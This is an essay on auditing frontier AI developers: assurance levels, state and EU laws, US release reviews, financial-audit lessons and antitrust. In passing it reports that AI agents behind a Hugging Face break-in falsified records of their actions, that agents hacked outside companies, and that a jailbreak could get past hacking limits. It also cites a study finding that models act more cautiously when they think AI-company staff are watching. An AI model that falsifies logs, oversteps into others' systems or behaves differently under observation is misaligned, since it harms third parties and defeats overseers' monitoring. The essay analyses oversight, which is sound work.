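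In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts for the research. The second promise matters as much as the first because a researcher who loses access halfway through a study may have no usable results. The proposal would let independent reviewers such as universities approve researchers in advance, to stop criminals from claiming the same protection. Companies could still block suspicious users, but they would no longer be the only ones deciding who may look for faults in their products.

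## Outside audits and what the law requires

A model test checks something about a model, such as whether it can break into a web server, while an audit examines the company that built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as outside work that verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The lead author, Miles Brundage, ran OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024. Several co-authors work for organisations that could win audit work, including Apollo Research, METR and UL Solutions, so they have some interest in audits being adopted.

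A test can be right about one model and still mislead people about its developer. An outsider who examined only OpenAI's internal coding agents in early 2026 would have seen working monitors, and missed their absence from the hacking tests behind the Hugging Face break-in. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake portfolio blindness, and they warn of three others:

- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so customers get a different system from the one the testers saw.
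- Parts that are safe alone become dangerous together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may do the same work in small steps as an agent.
- The company protects its public service well but leaves the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

An auditor therefore also looks at security, at models that only staff use, at how the company uses its chips and at who makes safety decisions.

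### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can justify very different amounts of confidence, and the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to indicate how much each audit justifies.

| Level | Time | Main access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its chain of thought and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that take skill to draw out, practices that differ from the documents, and any deliberate concealment |
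| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, compute and incident records, and interviews in several departments | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
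| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware, and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the conclusions rest mainly on evidence the auditor has gathered. Audits at both levels are better at catching mistakes than lies. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and its designers intended it for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

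Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers is AAL-2. This group might include any company that, during the previous year, had built a system no more than three months behind the best.

The main argument for AAL-1 as a baseline is that a few outside reviews had already reached it, which shows it is feasible. The most advanced developers need a higher level because their systems are the newest and least understood. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors worked out how to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic had the length and some of the access of an AAL-2 audit, but covered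 only one subject, the speed of research.

By a very rough estimate, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are tiny compared with what the largest developers spend on compute, so the fee is a weak objection for them. Staff time and the risk of leaks are more serious objections.

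### One claim at each level

Suppose an auditor is checking a company's claim that "no model is used internally without review". The figures in this example are invented.

**AAL-1.** The auditor looks at one new coding model. The company hands over its policy on internal use and its review of the model, and the auditor interviews the people responsible. The review is dated 3 March, and the company says that staff first used the model on 5 March. The auditor can report that the documents support the claim for this model, but has only a signed statement for all the others.

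**AAL-2.** The auditor gets a list of the 60 models in internal use, picks 20 at random and compares each approval with the records of who used the model and when. The auditor may also learn from interviews that engineers treat the review as a formality. But if three of the 60 models had no review, a sample of 20 would miss all three about 29% of the time. It would also miss any model that isn't on the list. Such a gap can be an honest mistake, as when OpenAI's staff overlooked one version of the Hugging Face prototype while shutting down the others.

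At **AAL-3**, the auditor no longer depends on the company's list of models. Compute accounting, which tracks what the company's chips are doing, lets the auditor match each large job to a model and its review. A large job that matches no known model suggests that the company left one off the list. The method works as long as nobody has tampered with the monitoring.

At **AAL-4**, the auditor assumes that somebody may have tried to deceive it. The hardware keeps records that are very hard to alter without being noticed, several independent teams check the evidence, and employees can earn a bounty for reporting unexplained computing. A company determined to hide a model would probably fail, but much of the technology this level requires isn't ready.

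At every level, the auditor also has to decide what counts as a review. If a manager glances at a form for five minutes, the claim that a manager reviewed it is literally true. So an audit needs a standard as well as a claim, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found no detailed criteria for frontier AI that everyone accepted.

### Duties to publish, report and test

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that share much of their wording. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They place the heaviest duties on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The European Union has a binding AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with it.

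| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Publish | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same | Summaries where they help to reduce risk. The regulator gets fuller versions |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
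| Test | As the company's own framework describes | The same | The same | Required, including adversarial tests |
| Outside checks | Company describes its use of outsiders | The same | Independent audit every year | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions |

SB 53 followed a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text of the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes and to justify any significant change within 30 days. The report on a new model must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and outsiders' role in them. A system card can serve as this report. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier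 AI Models* (2026).

The states' incident-reporting rules would probably not have covered much of what went wrong in 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, like the other two states' laws, defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means harm on the scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage.

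Neither the Hugging Face break-in nor the breach of Australia's Medicare portal is known to have done anything like that. They could qualify only under the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception has to happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records of their actions, so lawyers could argue over whether that case qualifies. The Medicare breach looks like a weaker fit. Even when the rules apply, the company has to tell the state, and the victim may still have to wait to be told.

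Large developers must also send each state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public report is due only when outsiders get access to the model, so OpenAI would not have had to publish one for the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

None of the three states requires a particular test or sets a pass mark. A developer describes how it will look for dangerous abilities and then has to do what it described. In New York and Illinois, a developer that doesn't can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

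### The Illinois audit

The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework. On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which provides one by requiring independent audits of frontier developers. Illinois was the first state to require them, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

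The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have access to expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. However, the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.

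The auditor's report has to state whether the company substantially complied, describe any important failures and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The lead auditor signs it. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

The audit covers only the part of the act on frameworks and disclosures, not the 72-hour deadline or the whistleblower protections. A company with a vague framework will find it easier to pass than one that made precise promises. The state's attorney general has a right to see only the redacted report. The act sets no minimum length or level of assurance for the audit, so one company's might be close to AAL-1 and another's close to AAL-2. Readers would have to work out the difference from the description of the methods.

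A developer can follow an equivalent federal rule instead, but only if that rule also requires outside audits. A company therefore couldn't use a weaker federal standard to avoid the audit unless Congress overrode the state law.

### Europe's conditions for outside evaluation

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

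Under that chapter, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to its own staff, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through a full risk assessment. The second is for a company that looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find any who were qualified. That company must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

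Both exceptions seem reasonable. Repeating every test for a minor update would waste scarce experts' time, and some specialists are hard to find. But the developer makes the first judgment about whether two models are similar enough, and a developer that offers poor pay and little access will attract fewer candidates. The code requires outside tests of models, which is less than an audit of the company, but it covers more dangers than the American laws. Brundage and colleagues judged that it fully covered misuse and unintended behaviour, while the California and New York laws covered them only in part.

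### How Washington came to review releases

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, already ran voluntary tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes, but the Trump administration had mostly resisted regulating AI. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* attributes the administration's change of course to the hacking ability of models such as Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

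Trump was due to sign a broad executive order on 21 May 2026 but put it off, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders. In the narrower order he signed on 2 June, he asked developers to give the government 30 days with a model before release but did not require a licence or approval, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). National security agencies lead a classified process to decide which models are covered and to assess them, as WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

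Ten days later, the government issued a binding order. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June in a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Its legal basis was export control, which normally governs the sale of sensitive goods abroad. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that night, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

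In a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak that could get past Fable's limits on hacking work, and it considered the problem narrow. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

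The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day on terms it had agreed to, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The public record doesn't show whether the jailbreak justified the order, but the episode showed that the government could take a frontier model off the market within hours. Export law was poorly suited to this, because a dangerous user may well be American. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

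Little is known about how the voluntary reviews work. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not disclose the document, the measures or the start date. The tests cover AI models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

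The testing centre has become less open too. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November the Commerce Department's testing staff worked under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

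There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. It is much harder to justify hiding the rules, such as what result would cause concern and how a company can respond to it. Thirty days would be a real improvement on the ten business days that METR had with Mythos 5.1. But the known part of the review covers one danger in one model, so a good result wouldn't show that the company protects its weights or controls internal use.

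### Lessons from Enron and the 737 MAX

In finance, companies have long paid their own auditors. Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. Enron paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, so an auditor who challenged the accounts would have risked losing both the audit and the other work. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts.

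The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It put a board committee, instead of managers, in charge of hiring the auditor, and required lead partners to hand over to a colleague after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them. Conflicts of interest persisted. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors can follow every procedure and still miss the larger problem.

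A narrow scope can mislead people even when the auditor is honest. Many investors believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise less than that. Accountants partly address this by stating whether they offer "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. The idea behind the AALs comes from this practice.

Aircraft certification shows what can happen when a company certifies its own work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees carry out many of its checks. On the 737 MAX, Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software more power late in the design, and key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change. The software could act on a faulty reading from a single sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

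In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do this work, banned managers from interfering with them and made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems. AI companies have even more freedom to judge themselves, as OpenAI did with its security for Astra.

Illinois has adopted some of the safeguards from finance:

| Safeguard | In the Illinois act? |
|---|---|
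| Payment doesn't depend on the result | Yes |
| Auditor and client have no financial interest in each other | Yes |
| Lead auditor signs the report | Yes |
| Auditor discloses conflicts of interest | Yes |
| Limits on selling the client other services | Not mentioned |
| Cap on income from one client | Not mentioned |
| Waiting period before staff move between auditor and client | Not mentioned |
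| Public body that inspects the auditors | No |

The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which may bring in some of the missing rules. Others will be hard to copy from financial auditing, where rules often treat a client as a threat to the auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist auditor could easily pass that limit with its first contract. Many of the best-qualified experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and let other specialists take part if they disclose theirs. They also want auditors to be paid with money that doesn't come from the audited company, and would require this at AAL-3.

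AI auditors could adopt another rule from finance without a new institution. When a client withholds important evidence, a financial auditor has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. An AI auditor who couldn't see the records of internal use could do the same, and readers would then know that nobody outside the company had checked those records.

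## How much outside scrutiny is appropriate

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for a law that would let the US government stop the company from training a model. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture means an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

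### What the companies and their staff have asked for

Amodei's position hardened during the year. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared lawmakers to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He wanted frontier models to go through testing and auditing as cars, aircraft and drugs do, and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any that failed, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. In September he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes five elements for a law, which Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

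- Companies would assess the risk whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, internal use or training.
- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators "roughly employee-like access".
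- A much stronger model could not help build its successors until a waiting period had passed. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- The law would slow the rate at which AI improves across the industry. Amodei would have an agency hold back models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay the same day. They want companies to share limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and to raise those limits only as safeguards prove effective. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that they name no government role and no means of enforcement. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits that day.

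Staff at AI companies had earlier used an open letter of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). OpenAI supported the letter and said it hoped to work on such tools with the government and other developers, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

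Two agreements that autumn called for less outside scrutiny. One was a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six companies signed on 29 September (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

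The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could keep its promise while deciding that outside testing was inappropriate for the model outsiders most wanted to examine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

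### Why a company shouldn't be the only judge

Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlights this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. OpenAI started its public list of incidents only after outsiders had exposed one of them. Defenders of self-assessment can still argue that developers know their own systems best, and that OpenAI itself found most of the incidents it has published.

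People outside the company also bear part of the harm. OpenAI's agents hacked into at least two outside companies in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Those companies had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

One alternative to inspection is to make developers pay for the damage they cause. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) cites Lina Khan, who used to lead the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Khan thinks the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable. Liability gives a company a financial reason to avoid harming others, and it doesn't require inspectors. But a company worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it. Victims also have to know what happened before they can sue. OpenAI took 83 days to tell an Australian agency about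 the Medicare breach, and until then the agency had no reason to sue. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and would not let a company escape a lawsuit by showing that it had followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

A company can also withdraw access it gave voluntarily. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Sacks draws the opposite lesson from companies' freedom to act, asking why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down (reported in Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*).

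Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. These are real concessions, but each company decided how long to wait and can reverse that decision.

Suppose two rival AI companies promise to pause training, with payoffs invented for illustration. If both keep the promise, each gains 8. If both break it, each gains 5. If only one breaks it, that company gains 10 and the other gains 3. Each company does better by training in secret, whatever the other does, so both break the promise and get 5 instead of 8. If inspectors catch every secret training run, a penalty greater than 2 makes keeping the promise the better choice. If they catch only half, the penalty has to be greater than 4. Inspection and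 penalties can therefore partly substitute for each other, but a voluntary promise with no penalty fails even if inspectors catch every run.

### Whether the rules protect the largest companies

Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks portrays the alarm about AI as a political ploy by the biggest developers. Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that large companies don't need to capture regulators when the rules come from the companies themselves. Karpf, who wants more government enforcement, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but similarly complains that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

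The cost of compliance gives this objection some force. A moderately thorough (AAL-2) audit may cost $1 million, which is about 0.006% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 but a fifth of the annual revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million. If every developer had to buy the same audit, the largest could easily afford it, but some of their smaller competitors would close.

Some of Amodei's proposals would hurt the leading companies most. For example, a waiting period on research with the newest models would have little effect on a company that has no such model. His capability thresholds are more open to the accusation of regulatory capture, because a newcomer that reached a threshold a year after Anthropic would need similar safeguards but have far fewer people to build them, and Anthropic would already be selling its model.

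The usual remedy is to place more duties on larger companies, as the American state laws do with a revenue threshold. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, though, because a well-funded laboratory with no customers might train a model that can break into a power grid. A better rule would require audits based on a model's abilities and use the company's revenue to decide who pays. The government could test a small developer's dangerous model for free. Company experts could advise on the tests but shouldn't have a vote, and the agency should publish their advice.

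Developers who publish their models' weights need different treatment. They can't withdraw a model or monitor everyone who runs it, so mistakes are permanent and checks before release matter more. After release, outsiders can examine the model without permission. Requiring every developer to monitor its users would in practice ban open weights, even if nobody intended it. A group of companies defended open models in a public letter in the summer of 2026. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign the letter, but said in its own statement that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

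### Secrets, delay and the shortage of auditors

Auditors rarely need to take a company's most valuable secrets off its premises. Anthropic already gives its unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Letting ten auditors read it in a locked room, on the company's computers, would increase the number of readers by at most 5%. The auditors could also test a model there without receiving a copy of its weights.

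Secure rooms also suit what some auditors say they need. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said.

An auditor who sees a training method in a locked room can still remember it and mention it later at a rival company. Using separate teams for competing clients would help, as would barring auditors from joining a competitor for a year. Both measures would worsen the shortage of auditors, so it makes sense to apply them only to people who see training methods, not to those who only check incident records.

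The dispute over delay has already changed American policy. According to PPC Land, a draft of Trump's executive order gave the government 90 days to review a model, but the version he signed gives it 30. Fortune (2026) suggests that a longer period might have looked too burdensome in a competitive industry. Trump had said about the earlier version that he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead.

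A fixed time limit on reviews lets a company plan its launch and stops a slow agency from blocking a model by doing nothing. But if the period starts on the day of the request, a company can use up three weeks collecting the records. American merger review avoids this problem. When officials ask the companies for more information, the final waiting period normally starts only after the companies have substantially complied. An AI review could work the same way. If time ran out, the company could release the model but would have to publish a list of the unfinished tests. The few models that might cause a catastrophe should need explicit approval. A minor update shouldn't trigger a full review, because the value of waiting depends on the possible loss.

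Time spent on useless requirements is harder to defend. *When Power Writes the Rules* reports Amodei's complaint that unimportant rules can take up 95% of Anthropic's compliance work. The figure comes from someone who has to comply, but the problem is plausible because tests in this field go out of date within months. Lawmakers could give each detailed requirement an expiry date, so that someone would have to justify keeping it.

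A shortage of qualified people may be the tightest limit on outside scrutiny. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. Karpf saw Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and doubts that independent evaluators could resist that kind of pay. An evaluator who works beside company staff and earns a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for a job there.

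Developers could afford to match those salaries. Thirty evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $12 million a year, which is 0.07% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 alone. Keeping developers from controlling the money would be harder. They could pay a levy to a public body, which would choose the auditors and set their pay. Developers must also be unable to choose a more lenient body. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American savings banks paid fees to a federal supervisor and could leave it by changing their type of charter. Washington Mutual, the largest of them, collapsed under that agency's supervision, and Congress later abolished the agency.

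Government funding can also expose testers to pressure, as reportedly happened to the Commerce Department's testing staff. A levy fixed for five years would make it harder for a company or a president to punish an auditor for one unfavorable report.

Regulators could also waste less of the auditors' time. Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum standard and leaves states free to go further. That is reasonable, but several states could then demand separate audits of the same controls. The states could instead accept one shared audit and add questions only where their laws differ.

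### When a weak audit does harm

Suppose that 10 of 100 companies have a serious gap in their controls. A weak audit finds 3 of the gaps, and the companies fix them. The other 97 companies get a clean report, but 7 of those reports are wrong. If customers trust the reports and give the audited models twice as much access to their systems, the 7 remaining gaps are as dangerous to them as 14 would have been before, so customers are worse off than before the audit. A strong audit that found 9 of the gaps would leave 1, and customers would be much safer than before, even with twice the access.

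Critics of Amodei's plan doubt that evaluators inside a company could do their job well. Chiodo expects them to make friends at staff drinks on Friday nights, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Karpf compares it to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron and points out that supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it. Amodei partly answers Karpf in his November plan by asking for a law, but evaluators could still become friends with the staff under a law. The agency could move evaluators to another company every two years. It would lose some of their knowledge with each move, so the moves should be staggered.

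Redactions are another weak point. Amodei says Anthropic could remove sensitive security, legal or commercial information from the evaluators' reports, but not findings simply because they were unfavourable. Edwards expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". METR's work at Anthropic supports her concern, since the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public body that pays the auditors could hear the company's reasons in private and then decide disputed redactions.

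Publishing an audit's scope is the easiest way to protect against false reassurance. An auditor can state which systems the audit covered, how long it lasted, what the company refused to show and which questions remain open, without revealing how a model works. Readers of the weak audit above would then know not to double their exposure. The same applies to governments. On 9 September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the rules for the federal reviews. The signatories supported the aim of safe AI but objected to a confidential process.

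A model may behave better than usual even during a thorough audit. In August, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on who they thought was talking to them, and tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, and newer models no longer reveal in their reasoning that they have recognised someone. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's work when it doesn't think it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples can't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor therefore needs both ordinary samples and tests of rare dangers, and should say which supports each conclusion.

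### The antitrust problem

Within nine hours of Amodei's September call for a slower pace, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed the idea, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported.

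American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable limits to competition. If rival car makers secretly agreed to delay their new models, buyers would pay the same price for older designs. Chatbot subscribers could make a similar complaint if AI companies agreed to improve their products more slowly. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that the companies agreed, because each might have decided for itself that slowing down was wise. The law also generally protects companies that ask the government for new rules, even when the rules would hurt competitors.

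Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings. AI companies that privately agreed on launch dates for safety reasons would risk a similar ruling.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work does not have to wait for one. Opponents see a waiver as cover for collusion. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes a demand that companies stop pretending they need the law "suspended so you can form a cartel". Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November also opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators.

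Guidance would probably be enough for most safety work. Warning a rival about a new jailbreak does little to reduce competition, and neither does using the same test for biological risks. Agreeing on how much compute to use or when to launch could reduce competition a great deal, so companies should leave those decisions to a law that binds them all. An independent evaluator can also help by reviewing each company's confidential plans and reporting whether the company kept its own promises, without passing the plans to its competitors.

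### A proportional rule in three cases

A proportional rule would give auditors more access the more harm a system could do and the less outsiders can otherwise see of it. Auditors would return more often to systems that change faster. They would publish their conclusions by default and hold back only the details that would help an attacker or a competitor.

| | Small product built on another firm's model | Widely used chatbot | Unreleased frontier model used for AI research |
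|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The product's instructions, permissions and complaints | Versions with and without safeguards, incident records and privacy-protected samples of use | Logs, chain of thought, compute records and staff, all on company premises |
| Frequency | Self-check at launch and after major changes. Outside check for high-stakes uses or after serious harm | Yearly audit, plus tests before a much stronger model or a large change in safeguards | Before wide internal use, then continuously |
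| Publication | Which model it uses, what it can do and known limits | Scope, failure rates, conclusions and the company's reply | Scope, conclusions and any refusal of access. Full report to the regulator |

Even the cheapest grade of frontier audit, at about $300,000, would be out of proportion for a twelve-person company that sells dental clinics an assistant for booking appointments. The company can't inspect the underlying model and would learn little from a second audit of it. Its own mistakes are more likely to involve permissions, such as letting the assistant read every patient's file when it needs only the calendar. A short checklist can catch that kind of mistake.

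People will disagree about what counts as high stakes. A company of the same size that recommends drug doses could kill someone, so exempting it for having few staff would be hard to defend. A tool that ranks job applicants is harder to judge, because the harm is less visible but may affect thousands of people.

The chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, so even a rare failure affects many people. Given Transluce's findings, some of the auditors' test accounts should look like those of ordinary users. A yearly audit alone would miss changes such as Anthropic's loosening of Fable 5's biology safeguards two months after launch.

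Privacy is a serious objection to letting outsiders read conversations, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. Some would accept samples with the names removed, while others would allow only conversations that users had agreed to share, even though those users may not be typical. People can also reasonably disagree about whether an auditor should be able to delay a launch over flattery or bad emotional advice. The case for allowing a delay is much stronger when the danger is a biological weapon.

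**The research model** needs the closest scrutiny of the three because no customers see it and it may help to build its successor, although the public should see the fewest details about it. Evaluators could compare the company's compute records with its list of approved models, review what the model's agents have been doing and ask staff about anything odd.

People will disagree about how long any waiting period should be. If a much stronger model arrived every 110 days, Anthropic's 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of research 13% of the time. A 60-day wait would raise that to 55%, and a 90-day wait to 82%, so the company would do most of its research with the previous model. People who fear runaway progress would see that as the purpose of the rule, while those who think that better models will soon help to solve alignment, or that a Chinese developer would use the time to catch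 up, would see it as the main drawback.

People will also disagree about who should be able to stop the training. Amodei would give the government that power but wants a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Both sides can cite the June order against Fable 5, because officials acted within hours but did not explain the danger in their letter. A stop of a week or two, with written reasons and a quick appeal to a judge, would limit the damage from a mistaken order, but it would not satisfy people who distrust the government more than the companies.
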